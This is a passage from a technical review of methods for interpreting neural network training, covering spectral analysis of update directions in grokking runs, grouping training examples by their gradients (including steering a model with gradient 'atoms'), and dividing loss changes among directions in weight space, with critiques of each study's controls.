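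Concentration also doesn't clearly separate runs that generalise from those that don't. Xu's abstract gives 68 to 83 percent for all 36 runs, including those on operations that never generalised, and the main text describes the first component's share as moderately high without weight decay. Xu later tested networks on tracking the nesting depth of brackets and on SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions. On these tasks, the first component's share was 70 to 90 percent in grokking runs and 15 to 30 percent in controls. But the controls had no weight decay, so the difference could come from weight decay itself.

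The timing was also inconsistent. In one run of the bracket task, the first component's share peaked at step 600 and then fell from about 87 to 52 percent, and grokking came at step 2,900. On SCAN, the share kept rising during and after grokking. Xu concludes that a falling share doesn't always precede grokking.

To test whether the leading directions matter, Xu shrank the part of each gradient outside 16 of them, starting at step 500. Removing 75 percent of that part delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, and removing all of it prevented grokking in all 12 runs. This shows that motion along the 16 directions is not enough for grokking. Song and colleagues similarly found that training stalled when restricted to the sharpest directions. Xu takes the result as evidence that grokking requires motion along the leading directions, but the experiment did not block that motion.

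When Xu used 16 random directions as a control, partial shrinking had almost no effect. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a random 16-dimensional subspace contains almost none of the gradient. Shrinking the part outside it therefore shrinks nearly the whole gradient by the same factor, and Adam largely cancels such a change because it rescales gradients by their recent size. Shrinking the part outside the leading directions changes the relative sizes of the gradient's components, which Adam doesn't undo. A better control would use random directions that contain as much of the gradient as the leading ones.

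Xu also measured how much the result of two gradient steps depends on their order, which is a sign of curvature. The resulting difference vectors lay almost entirely outside the span of the leading directions, but so would nearly any vector, since 24 random directions out of 290,000 contain less than 1 percent of a typical vector's length. The leading directions contained 1.8 to 2.9 times more of these vectors than random subspaces did. The vectors were therefore more aligned with the leading directions than chance would produce, although the abstract calls them "predominantly orthogonal", even relative to random baselines.

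### A sliding window of 20 updates

A PCA of the whole run mixes early and late training. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) instead decomposes the last 20 updates at each point in training, using only the 131,072 attention weights. Working with updates also avoids the random-walk effect. The dot products between the 20 updates form a 20 × 20 table with a few large eigenvalues. Xu calls the boundary between these and the remaining eigenvalues the spectral edge, and the directions above it the edge directions.

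The main statistic is the gap between the second and third eigenvalues. It fell in all 12 grokking runs, by a factor of 15 to 110 (40 on average), but in only one of 24 controls. Xu's table lists that control under the two operations that never generalised, but *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026), the framework paper for the series, identifies it as a run on a²+b² that grokked unusually late. If so, the exception supports the link between the gap and generalisation.

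The separation is impressive but hard to interpret. The gap is an absolute difference, so it shrinks whenever the updates get shorter, even if their directions stay the same. These eigenvalues scale with the square of the update length, so updates about 6.3 times shorter would produce the average 40-fold fall. Dividing the gap by the sum of the eigenvalues would remove this effect.

Xu also interprets the fall in two incompatible ways. The paper on functional modes treats a shrinking gap as the top two directions separating from the rest. The earlier paper treats it as the second eigenvalue approaching the third, which makes the second direction unstable. A smaller difference fits the second reading better. Either way, greater concentration isn't a sign of generalisation here, because the ratio between eigenvalues at the edge was higher in runs without weight decay than in grokking runs before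 they generalised.

### Where the directions are in the network

Xu then tried three standard ways of interpreting the edge directions. One was to check whether each direction corresponded to a single attention head, in which case most of it would lie in that head's weights. The largest share in any block was about 14 percent, which Xu compares with the 12.5 percent expected from an even spread over eight heads. But Xu's blocks also separate four kinds of matrix, so there are 32 of them, and an even spread would put only about 3 percent in each. The directions may therefore be less evenly spread than Xu says, though clearly no single block contains them.

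Xu next tested whether moving the weights along a direction changes the activations in a simple way. Xu shifted the weights slightly and recorded the change in the network's final internal state for many pairs of inputs. These changes had an effective rank of about 40 out of 128, so they didn't reduce to one or two activation patterns.

The last test used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. For each edge direction, Xu listed the 20 features out of 512 that changed most, and measured the overlap between lists as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in at least one list. The overlaps ranged from 0.25 to 0.60, no better than for random directions in weight space, which gave average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.83. Two lists drawn at random would overlap by only about 0.02, so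 a few features evidently change a lot however the weights change. In an earlier paper, *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (Xu, 2026), sparse autoencoders had also failed to isolate the main computation, although training paths collapsed to three or four dimensions.

### Waves over the inputs

Xu had more success asking which inputs a direction affects. Moving the weights slightly along a direction v changes the network's internal state on each input pair (a,b). Let f(a,b) be the squared size of that change. For addition, Xu averaged f over all pairs with the same sum modulo 97, which gives 97 numbers. A Fourier transform breaks these into waves of 48 frequencies. The concentration is the strongest wave's share of the total power.

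| Direction (addition) | Strongest frequency | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | 0.33 |
| Second | 26 | 0.16 |
| Third | 25 | 0.40 |
| Fourth, below the edge | 8 | 0.18 |
| Fifth, below the edge | 26 | 0.12 |

Xu compares the highest value, 0.40, with 0.021, the share each wave would have if the power were spread evenly. That baseline is too low because the concentration is the largest of 48 shares, and in random noise the largest share would average about 0.09. The directions below the edge are a better baseline. Their mean was 0.18, compared with 0.29 for the top three, though the second direction was less concentrated than the fourth. The agreement on frequencies 25 and 26 is stronger evidence, especially since earlier work had found frequency 25 in the weights of networks trained on the same task.

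Multiplication gave the cleanest result. When Xu ordered the products from 0 to 96, the concentration was at most 0.11, about what noise would produce. But every number from 1 to 96 is a power of 5 modulo 97, and multiplying two powers of 5 adds their exponents. For example, 5¹ × 5² = 5³ = 125, which is 28 modulo 97. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm. Xu then set zero aside and ordered the products by their exponents, which changed only the sequence of the averages. All three leading directions now peaked at frequency 29, and the first direction's concentration rose from 0.054 to 0.32. The same reordering cut the concentration for addition to between 20 and 30 percent of its earlier value, so reordering doesn't create waves in general.

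The result did not hold for subtraction. The three leading directions peaked at frequencies 16, 6 and 32, but their concentration averaged about 0.16, the same as for directions below the edge. Xu reports this as a negative result and suggests that subtraction might need a different basis. That explanation is awkward because subtracting b modulo 97 is the same as adding 97 − b, so the two tasks have the same algebra. If edge directions reliably identify the waves a network uses, they should have done so about as well for subtraction as for addition.

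For a²+b², Xu tried five kinds of Fourier analysis and found no dominant wave. The formula can be rewritten as (a+b)² − 2ab, so the network might combine addition with multiplication. To test this, Xu fitted a linear regression to the change in internal state, using waves over sums, waves over products, and then cross-terms, which multiply the two kinds of wave together. The table gives R², the fraction of the variation explained.

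| Waves in the regression | Addition | Multiplication | a²+b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over sums | 0.17–0.29 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Over products | 0.02 | 0.11–0.26 | 0.02 |
| Both kinds | 0.18–0.31 | 0.12–0.27 | 0.03–0.04 |
| Both kinds and cross-terms | 0.29–0.40 | 0.23–0.37 | 0.15–0.16 |

Adding cross-terms to the regression raises R² by about 0.1 in all three tasks. Xu argues that they help specifically with a²+b², where R² quadruples to 0.16, but the increase looks larger there only because R² starts near zero. Even with the cross-terms, the regression for a²+b² leaves 84 percent of the variation unexplained.

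A network that learned addition, multiplication and a²+b² together provides better evidence of shared computation. Its concentration for a²+b² at frequency 26, which is the frequency characteristic of addition, was 0.20, compared with 0.09 in a network that learned a²+b² alone. Xu hasn't yet trained a network on a²+b² and only one of the other operations, which would show where the shared structure comes from.

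The successes depended on knowing what to look for. Someone who didn't know that the task was multiplication would have had little reason to reorder the outputs by discrete logarithm, and without that step the directions looked like noise. Xu acknowledges this and leaves open whether language models have comparable structure, since nobody knows the right basis for syntax or reasoning. The whole series also comes from one author, and its replications vary the random seeds and settings but don't involve independent researchers.

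### When weight decay supplies the direction

The leading direction of a training run can come almost entirely from weight decay rather than from the data. With AdamW, each update is the sum of a gradient part and a weight-decay part, −ηωθ, where η is the learning rate, ω the strength of the decay and θ the weights. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) measured how much each part contributed along the leading direction, using windows of five updates. Before grokking, the gradient supplied 98 percent in the bracket task and 89 percent on SCAN. At grokking, its share dropped to 5 percent and 0.2 percent, respectively.

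The leading direction then mostly reflects the shrinking of the weights. On SCAN this continued, and the direction had almost no functional content by Xu's measure (R² = 0.04). In the bracket task, however, the gradient's share was back at 87 percent late in training. So the leading direction can reflect learning at one point in a run and the shrinking of the weights at another.

Xu describes a paradox in the grokked bracket network. Moving the weights along the leading direction barely changed the output, but removing the top two directions from the attention weights lowered accuracy by 26 to 62 percentage points, depending on the stage of training. Removing random planes changed accuracy by less than 0.01 points. Xu concludes that the network depends on the direction's orientation and not on where the weights lie along it.

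There may be a simpler explanation. Weight decay moves the weights along the weight vector θ, so a direction that it dominates probably points largely along the current weights. A small movement in that direction rescales the weights slightly, which is often harmless. Removing the direction entirely could delete much of the attention layers' weights, whereas removing a random plane would delete almost none of them because the space is so large. Xu rules out such an effect on the grounds that both interventions remove two dimensions, but they can remove very different amounts of the weight vector. The control should have removed an equally large part of it.

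Turning off weight decay after grokking left the bracket network's test accuracy at 97.3 percent, compared with 98.2 percent when weight decay continued, so the network did not need the later compression to keep the general solution. Xu expects the same kind of direction to dominate in large language models, which have plenty of spare capacity to compress. If that is right, the leading update directions of a large model would reveal little about what it is learning.

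### Language-model training runs

*Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) applied sliding windows to the training updates of a language model with 51 million weights, trained on simple children's stories, and of GPT-2 with 124 million. Each update was the difference between checkpoints 200 steps apart, and the main window held ten updates. The paper's measurements cover the relative sizes of the singular values, not what the directions do.

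Xu describes the two leading directions as drift and oscillation. In the smaller model, the ratio of the second singular value to the third rose while the model was learning fastest, levelled off, and then fell at around step 7,500 in all four runs, about when the validation loss, measured on held-out text, stopped improving.

Whether the ratio predicts the loss depends on the window's length. With a window of ten updates, the loss changed one checkpoint before the ratio, but with 20, the ratio changed first. Xu attributes the reversal to the longer history in a larger window. But the paper's definition dates each window by its first update. If the comparison with the loss does the same, a longer window includes more updates from after its date, which could make the ratio appear to lead the loss even if it can't predict it.

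GPT-2's training data changed from one collection of web text to another partway through training, and the singular values shifted within 200 to 400 steps. The learning rate stopped decreasing and became constant at the same point, so the new text may not have caused the shift.

The simplest alternative to an SVD is drift speed, the length of the average update in the window. In the smaller model, the singular-value ratio tracked the validation loss more closely than drift speed did in two runs and less closely in the other two. In GPT-2, the ratio of the third singular value to the fourth correlated with the loss at 0.87, compared with 0.60 for drift speed. But Xu had ranked the ratios by their correlation with the loss, and this one came first, while the ratio used for the smaller model came last, at 0.21.

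## Grouping training examples by their gradients

Researchers can use per-example gradients to group weight changes by the examples that produce them, rather than by when they happened, as a PCA of a training run does. The premise is that if a network uses the same component on two examples, changing that component's weights affects the loss on both, so both gradients should be large in those weights and small elsewhere. A set of examples with similar gradients would then suggest a shared computation, and their average gradient would give a direction in weight space for that computation.

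The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, which is the dot product of two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. For a single token, a layer's gradient is ghᵀ, and the dot product of two such matrices splits into two factors:

(g₁h₁ᵀ)·(g₂h₂ᵀ) = (g₁·g₂)(h₁·h₂)

For the whole network, these products add up over the layers. Within a layer, two tokens have similar gradients only if their inputs h and error signals g are both similar. Comparing activations would ignore g, even though the network might use the same h for different purposes.

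The formula also shows how the premise can fail. The error signal contains the embedding of the correct token, so two predictions of "the" can have similar gradients even if the network arrived at them in different ways. Whole responses with the same format can also have similar gradients, because they share formatting tokens such as bullets.

Response length can also affect how similar two examples' gradients are. A document's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients, and fine-tuning usually trains the model to predict a marker that ends the response. That marker is about half of what the model has to predict in a one-word answer, but only about half a percent in a 200-token essay. So one-word answers to unrelated questions may have similar gradients just because they all stop after one word.

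A single example can also need several skills. If two skills have perpendicular gradients a and b of equal length, an example that needs both has the gradient a + b, whose cosine similarity with each is 0.71. A clustering method has to put this example in the cluster for a, the cluster for b, or a third cluster that looks like a separate skill.

### One skill per token

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, developed an early method for grouping examples by their gradients to test a theory of why language models improve so smoothly as they get larger. They suppose that models learn discrete skills, which they call quanta, starting with the most useful. If the kth skill helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), a model that has learned the first n skills has a remaining loss proportional to n^−α, which is the kind of smooth curve researchers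 observe. To test the theory on a real model, they needed a way to find the skills and count how often each was used.

The Quanta Discovery from Gradients algorithm computes the gradient of the loss on each token and scales it to length one. It then converts the angle between every pair of gradients into a similarity score from 0 to 1. Finally, it applies spectral clustering, which treats the tokens as points in a network, to find groups with strong links inside and weak links between them.

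They ran it on the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million weights outside its embeddings, using 10,000 tokens from a large text collection. They used only tokens with a loss below 0.1, so the model gave the right token a probability of at least 90 percent. The gradients of such confident predictions are tiny, so scaling them to equal length is essential.

Many of the 400 clusters were coherent, though not all. One contained different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence. Most clusters, however, consisted of predictions of the same token. Michaud and colleagues read them and judged that the token usually followed for a consistent reason. Clusters from a model trained on children's stories included "time" after "Once upon a" and a comma after phrases like "One day". Sorting the text by its last few words would also find many of these.

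Michaud and colleagues also left out tokens that the model could predict by copying a three-token phrase from earlier in the text. Such tokens are very common, and they were hard to cluster together in early experiments. This exception is worrying because copying is one of the best-understood mechanisms in language models. Based on the formula for the dot product, the difficulty may be that the copied tokens differ from case to case, so their error signals differ even when the mechanism is the same.

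Clustering assumes that each token depends on one skill, which Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic". Their comparison of Pythia models of increasing size is evidence against this assumption, because the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes, as it would if several skills contributed.

Michaud and colleagues also tried the method on an artificial task with 500 known subtasks, each of which is to determine whether the sum of three particular bits is odd. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average than gradients from different ones, but the cluster sizes were wrong. On a logarithmic plot of size against rank, the slope was about −1.1 when it should have been −1.4. For the language model, the theory predicted a slope of −1.08 and the clusters gave −1.24, which they count as rough agreement. Because the method was off by about 0.3 on the task where the correct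 slope was known, getting within 0.16 of the predicted slope doesn't provide much support for the theory.

### Several skills per example

Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, drop the assumption of one skill per example. Their method, NPEFF, computes a Fisher matrix F(x) for each example x by averaging over the model's possible answers to that example. It then approximates each F(x) as a weighted sum of rank-one matrices uuᵀ, where each u is a direction in weight space. All examples share the same matrices, but each has its own non-negative coefficients, and several of these can be large. To make the computation feasible, they compress the gradients with a random projection, then reconstruct each u in the full weight space, assuming that most of its entries are close to zero.

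The NPEFF paper compares NPEFF with five other methods on a language model with 360 million weights. One is a version of NPEFF that takes less compute and uses only the gradient of the log-probability of the model's own answer. Two more apply k-means clustering and an SVD to the same gradients, and the last two decompose activations. Each component was tested on whether the model gave the same answer to all 16 of the examples that the component described best. The table shows the percentage of components that passed this test for the four methods that use gradients.

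| Method | Sentiment, 2 classes | Question topic, 10 classes | User's intent, 151 classes | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 69.1 | 35.7 | 22.9 | 27.4 |
| NPEFF on gradients | 69.5 | 94.7 | 87.1 | 85.7 |
| Gradient clustering | 100.0 | 99.9 | 96.9 | 75.5 |
| SVD of gradients | 19.9 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 5.6 |

So clustering mostly sorted the examples by the model's answer, which a researcher can see without computing gradients. To see why in the two-class case, let d be the gradient of the positive class's score minus the negative class's score. The gradient of the answer's log-probability is a positive multiple of d if the model answers "positive" and a negative multiple if it answers "negative". Two examples that rely on the same weights can therefore have opposite gradients, and clustering separates them. The Fisher matrix is p(1 − p)ddᵀ, where p is the probability of the positive class,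 and it is the same for d and −d. With two classes, both versions of NPEFF decompose the same matrices once the matrices are scaled to equal size, which explains why 69.1 and 69.5 are so close.

A low percentage could mean a component captures something subtler than the answer, or nothing in particular. To tell these apart, Matena and Raffel looked for components whose top examples had the same true label but not the same model answer. On the sentiment task, 15.0 percent of NPEFF's components met this criterion, compared with 1.4 percent of the SVD's and none of the clusters.

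They also moved the weights along each direction and measured how much the predictions changed. On trivia, the change on a component's top examples was 45 times the change on random examples for NPEFF, 33 for gradient clusters and 4 for singular vectors. On sentiment, the ratios were 16.5, 3.8 and 5.6. Some selectivity is built in, because NPEFF picks top examples whose predictions are sensitive to changes along u. But the top examples were slightly less sensitive overall than random ones, so a small change in a random direction should give a ratio just below one.

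This is good evidence for the directions, but it counts against SVD, whose components blend skills, as expected from the toy example with two overlapping concepts. Human raters found a common theme in 78 percent of NPEFF's components for question topics and 90 percent for trivia, compared with 3 and 1 percent of random groups. A typical theme was questions about the year someone died. Matena and Raffel note that they haven't shown which algorithm the model uses on such questions.

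### From documents to atoms

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) applies a similar idea to the examples used to fine-tune a larger model, and uses the resulting directions to steer it. Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B with LoRA on 5,000 instruction-response pairs covering arithmetic, grammar correction, code, creative writing and other tasks. The LoRA adapter had 2.2 million trainable weights across 136 matrices.

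The method first computes one gradient per document at the fine-tuned weights. These gradients measure which weight changes would still improve the model's response to each document, so Rosser overstates what they show by describing them as what the model has learned.

Rosser next corrects for curvature using EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC that keeps its eigenvectors but measures the curvature λ along each one more accurately. In each of the 136 matrices, Rosser keeps the gradient's components along the top 50 eigenvectors and divides each by √λ (plus a small constant inside the root). Without this division, a few high-curvature directions would dominate the later steps. In the earlier example with gradients (3,0), (3,0) and (0,1), the first weight held 95 percent of the squared size. Dividing by the root of the average squared gradient along each weight leaves the two weights with half each.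 The drawback is that Rosser's method keeps only 6,800 dimensions, all among those with the highest curvature.

Rosser then scales the gradients to length one and applies sparse dictionary learning, which approximates each gradient ĝᵢ as a weighted sum of 500 shared directions, called atoms:

ĝᵢ ≈ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ dⱼ

A penalty on the sizes of the coefficients αᵢⱼ pushes most of them to zero. Unlike singular vectors, atoms don't have to be perpendicular, so the two unit vectors a and b, 45 degrees apart, can both be atoms. Their singular vectors were a blend and a contrast, and writing a in terms of those takes coefficients of 0.92 and 0.38, which add up to 1.31. With a itself as an atom, it needs only a single coefficient of 1. The penalty therefore favours the original concepts, provided they sometimes occur separately.

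The results depended heavily on the strength of the penalty. At 0.01, the median atom was active in about 2,500 documents and mixed unrelated patterns. At 0.1, which Rosser chose, it was active in about 100, which implies roughly ten active atoms per document. At 1.0, every coefficient was zero, as the standard form of the penalty guarantees, because the dot product of two unit vectors can't exceed 1.

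Rosser identifies the atoms worth looking at by their "coherence", which is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of original gradients from the 20 documents in which an atom is most active. Only 5 of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.5, and only 43 were above 0.1. Rosser considers most of the rest to be noise or overly broad mixtures. Finally, Rosser reverses the projection to turn an atom back into a change to all 2.2 million weights.

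The five most coherent atoms were short factual answers (0.725), grammar correction (0.672), yes-or-no questions (0.647), simple arithmetic (0.643) and sorting things into categories (0.614). Rosser concludes that atoms capture the type of task and not its topic, but answer length may also matter. Four of these five tasks have answers of a few words, while essays scored 0.154 and summaries 0.136. Another atom consisted of concise answers to mixed tasks, so brevity alone can apparently define an atom.

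The coherence score does little to rule this out because it uses the original gradients, in which high-curvature directions dominate again. Rosser also doesn't report the score of 20 random documents. A more useful baseline would be 20 documents with equally short answers to different kinds of questions. If their coherence were also around 0.6, the top of the ranking would reflect length more than computation.

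### Steering with atoms

Rosser tested five atoms by adding multiples of each one to the model's weights, at five strengths and in both directions, which gave ten altered models per atom. Each atom had its own 100 questions, of which about 60 invited the behaviour and the rest were neutral. A pattern-matching program checked the responses for the behaviour. For example, it counted a response as a bulleted list if at least two lines started with a hyphen, an asterisk or a bullet. The table gives the percentage of responses that matched, with the highest and lowest values among the ten altered models.

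| Behaviour | Coherence | Unaltered | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering yes or no | 0.647 | 39 | 51 | 0 |
| Writing code | 0.201 | 42 | 58 | 28 |
| "Refusal" | 0.111 | 50 | 55 | 0 |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33 | 94 | 0 |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58 | 59 | 8 |

The rise in bulleted lists from 33 to 94 percent is by far the strongest result. The change was also unselective. Only about 60 questions suited a list, so the altered model must have used bullets on most of the neutral questions too.

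The "refusal" atom comes from documents in which an instruction refers to a missing text and the response is "Please provide the input". It has nothing to do with dangerous requests. The fall from 50 to 0 percent means that the model stopped asking for the missing text and answered "Okay." instead, which is no more useful. Rosser suggests that the atom may really control how terse the model is.

Coherence did not predict how well an atom could steer. The atoms for bulleted and numbered lists were equally coherent, but steering raised the use of bulleted lists by 61 points and numbered lists by only 1. The most coherent of the five atoms, for yes-or-no answers, raised the rate of such answers by only 12 points. Rosser points out that numbered lists may have had no room to rise, because the unaltered model already used them on nearly as many questions as invited them. Five atoms are too few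 to show much more than that high coherence doesn't guarantee strong steering.

Rosser also observes that suppression seems easier than amplification, and proposes that it takes only one disrupted pathway to suppress a behaviour. Damage is a simpler explanation. A model that produces nonsense doesn't write numbered lists, and a pattern-matcher would record this as successful suppression. Rosser notes that at high strengths the yes-or-no model did lose coherence. (The paper also describes all five behaviours as suppressed to near zero, but code only fell to 28 percent.)

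The most important missing control is a random direction of the same length, tested at the same strengths. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of small random changes to a large pretrained model's weights improve its performance on some task, so we can't assume that random changes have no effect. A random change seems unlikely to raise the rate of bulleted lists to 94 percent, but a large one could easily reduce it to zero.

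Reporting the best of ten altered models also inflates the results. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tried 300 random weight changes on each of 18 models, kept the 20 that did best on one set of school maths problems, and tested them on another set. On average, only about a fifth of the 20 still improved the score. In Rosser's experiment, chance differences between the ten models could explain the rises of 1 and 5 points, but not the rise of 61.

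A second useful control would change the scores the model gives to each possible next token, without changing its weights. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, found that small weight changes act mainly by shifting these scores. Adding a random bias directly to the scores worked at least as well on most reasoning tasks. For the bulleted-list atom, the control would raise the scores of the hyphen and the bullet. If this also produced lists 94 percent of the time, the atom would amount to a preference for a few tokens.

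Rosser doesn't report how each atom affects the other four behaviours, which would show whether the effects are specific. Rosser also doesn't report a comparison with the average gradient of all documents that contain bulleted lists. Computing that average requires labels, but a program can supply them for formatting. An unsupervised method has the advantage that it can discover behaviours nobody thought to label, and the atom for missing input comes closest to being an example.

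### Gradients compared with text

*GradientSpace* (Sridharan, Ravikumar et al., 2025) argues that grouping examples by their gradients differs from grouping them by kind of text. Across 500 pairs of sentences, the similarity of the sentences' embeddings poorly predicted the similarity of their gradients in Llama-2-7B. The difference matters because sorting text takes less computation than clustering gradients, and would be enough if both gave mostly the same groups.

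They then clustered the gradients of a mixture of finance, story-writing, code and maths examples, and trained a separate LoRA adapter on each cluster. Some clusters spanned several subjects, such as one that combined programming terms with prices and calculations. A small additional model chose the adapter for each question. Accuracy was 59.1 percent, compared with 53.3 percent for clusters based on text embeddings, 48.1 percent for a single adapter trained on everything, and 38.3 percent for random clusters. Splitting up the data doesn't help by itself, since random clusters did worse than a single adapter. The comparison with text embeddings is less conclusive, because that method used five clusters and the gradient method found seven.

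The model that chooses the adapter receives only the text, and it chose correctly 99.4 percent of the time. Simply picking the cluster with the most similar average text embedding was correct 95.1 percent of the time. Text similarity is a poor guide to individual pairs of sentences, but it usually identifies the cluster an example belongs to. The clusters are therefore easy to recognise from the text, although gradients may have helped to define them.

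Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, try to get a model to use different ways of solving a problem instead of repeating the same one. When the training data has no labels for these ways of reasoning, they use gradient clusters instead, and report gains of up to 10 percent on a set of maths problems. However, in a number puzzle with two known search strategies, splitting the training data at random sometimes helped too, though never more than splitting it by strategy. Better performance after clustering is therefore only weak evidence that the clusters are distinct skills.

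### Tests with known answers

A network built to perform known computations provides a stricter test. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, designed several such networks to test their method, L3D. For each input, L3D picks another input at random, measures the distance between the network's two outputs, and takes the gradient of this distance with respect to the weights, holding the second input's output fixed. L3D uses this distance in place of the training loss, and its gradient is usually not small even where the network makes no mistakes.

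L3D then learns a set of directions in weight space, which Chrisman and colleagues call subnetworks. It scores each gradient on every direction, keeps only the largest 10 percent of the scores in a batch, and uses those to approximate the gradients. Each direction has low rank within each weight matrix, to save memory and because a circuit that handles few features should need only a few dimensions.

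The simplest test network has to reproduce five features after passing them through two hidden units. L3D found five directions in weight space, one for each feature. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the outputs for inputs with that feature, and a large enough move switched the feature off. In a network that computes weighted sums of ten inputs using circuits that share weights, the directions recovered the coefficients of the sums with an R² of 0.92. L3D also separated the five circuits of a network with four hidden layers that squares each of its inputs, and moving the weights along these directions still had selective effects.

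These results meet the conditions for insight better than any from the larger models, since the directions match known computations and changing them affects little else. However, the inputs were favourable because only a few features were active at a time, so the different skills rarely overlapped. Chrisman and colleagues could also choose the number of directions knowing the right answer. With only three directions for the five squares, L3D found three of the five circuits.

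In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable check on image generators, using gradients with respect to the prompt embedding instead of the weights. They trained a small model to draw shapes whose size, colour and position varied in known ways, and ran a PCA on 10,000 gradients at each of 20 stages of image generation. For squares, the recovered subspace matched the true one with precision and recall of 0.956. For circles, which had six varying attributes, precision fell to 0.726, so part of the recovered subspace corresponded to none of those attributes. Like the toy calculations, this result supports claims about subspaces more than claims about single components.

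Chrisman and colleagues also applied L3D to one attention block of a language model with 8 million weights, trained on children's stories. With 100 directions, the reconstruction error was 40 percent of the gradient's length. They present ten favourites, including directions for predicting "you" after "Thank", "a" after "Once upon", and a second name after "Lily and", and judge most of the 100 to be interpretable. One of the ten was active on 41 percent of inputs, which is a lot for a specialised circuit. In an image classifier, the error was lower, at 23 percent, but 40 percent of the directions were never used and the directions were harder to interpret, so accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee interpretability.

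For the language model, the researchers calculated which next tokens a tiny step along each direction would affect most. They did not report moving the weights further, although they had done so in the toy networks. It is therefore unknown whether the direction for "Thank you" could be removed without harming other phrases.

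## Splitting the loss curve along directions in weight space

Clustering by raw gradients compares examples at one point in training, while a PCA of a training run follows the weights over time without separating the examples. One can combine the two by calculating how much each example's loss changed because the weights moved along a particular direction, then looking for examples whose losses fell at the same time. If a network acquires skills abruptly, this could reveal skills that can't be seen in the overall loss curve.

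### Sudden drops with a smooth average

Suppose a network learns ten examples one after another, and the loss on example i at step t is

ℓᵢ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp((t − 100i)/25))

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts near 1, passes ½ at step 100i and ends near 0. Each example's loss falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in about 110 steps. The table shows two examples and the average of all ten.

| Step | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average of ten |
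|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 300 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 350 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 450 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The average takes 800 steps to fall from 0.9 to 0.1, and for most of that time it stays within 0.003 of a straight line. By the same arithmetic, the loss on a single example could follow the nearly straight line in the last column if the example depends on ten skills and the network learns each one by moving along a different direction in weight space.

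A smooth curve is not evidence of hidden steps, though. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives power-law curves, the shape researchers usually see in language models, from three different mechanisms and finds that the shape of the curve can't show which mechanism produced it. A mixture of gradual exponential declines at different rates is enough to produce a power law, without any hidden steps.

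The loss curves of individual tokens are better evidence. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded the loss on single tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion weights. A token's loss typically stayed high, dropped over a short interval and levelled off, and the drop came at about the same time in runs with different random seeds. Combining the distribution of these learning times with one average shape for the drop reproduced the slope of the overall loss curve. When they gave more weight to text whose tokens the model learns during a chosen stretch of training, the validation loss fell 11 percent faster. A sigmoid can describe only one drop in a token's loss, but Michaud and colleagues had found that the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes.

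### Dividing a loss change among the weights

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, traced changes in the loss to individual weights, a method they call Loss Change Allocation. If a training step changes the weights by Δθ, the loss changes by about

(∂L/∂θ₁)Δθ₁ + (∂L/∂θ₂)Δθ₂ + …

Each term is one weight's share of the change in loss. It is negative if the weight's movement lowered the loss, and zero if the weight stayed still or the loss was flat in its direction. Rescaling a weight changes the size of its gradient but not its share, because its derivative and its movement change by inverse factors, which cancel in the product.

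The approximation ignores curvature, so Lan and colleagues averaged the gradients at the start, middle and end of each step, with weights of 1, 4 and 1. They subdivided the step further until the shares added up to within 0.001 of the true change in loss.

In small image classifiers, changes to only 50 to 58 percent of the weights lowered the loss at a typical training step, and most weights alternated between lowering and raising it. In one network, changes to the first and last layers raised the loss over the whole run, possibly because these layers lagged behind the others in an oscillation. A single weight is therefore a noisy unit of analysis, and learning a skill presumably requires many weights to change together.

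### How POLCA works

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) adapts the method to directions and to single examples. The adapted version is called Projection-Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA).

They first build a basis of mutually perpendicular directions. At regular intervals during training, they remove the directions already in the basis from the Hessian and add the top eigenvector of what remains. They expect these directions to be interpretable because each may represent a decision boundary, which fits what Sabanayagam and colleagues found in small classifiers. Since the sharpest directions mostly oscillate, they then discard every direction along which the average loss rose over the whole run. An oscillating direction can still pass this filter if the average loss along it happens to end slightly lower than it started.

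Let b be a unit vector in the basis, and Δθ the weight change between two checkpoints. The share of example n's loss change that belongs to b is

cₙ(b) = (b·∇ℓₙ)(b·Δθ) + ½λₙ(b·Δθ)²

where λₙ is the curvature of the example's loss along b. The first term multiplies the slope of the loss along b by the distance the weights moved along b.

The two-weight valley shows why the curvature term can matter. For an average SGD step from (0.01, 0.5), the first term gives −0.01 for the x direction and the curvature term gives +0.013, so movement along x raises the loss slightly. Without the curvature term, movement along x would appear to lower the loss steadily.

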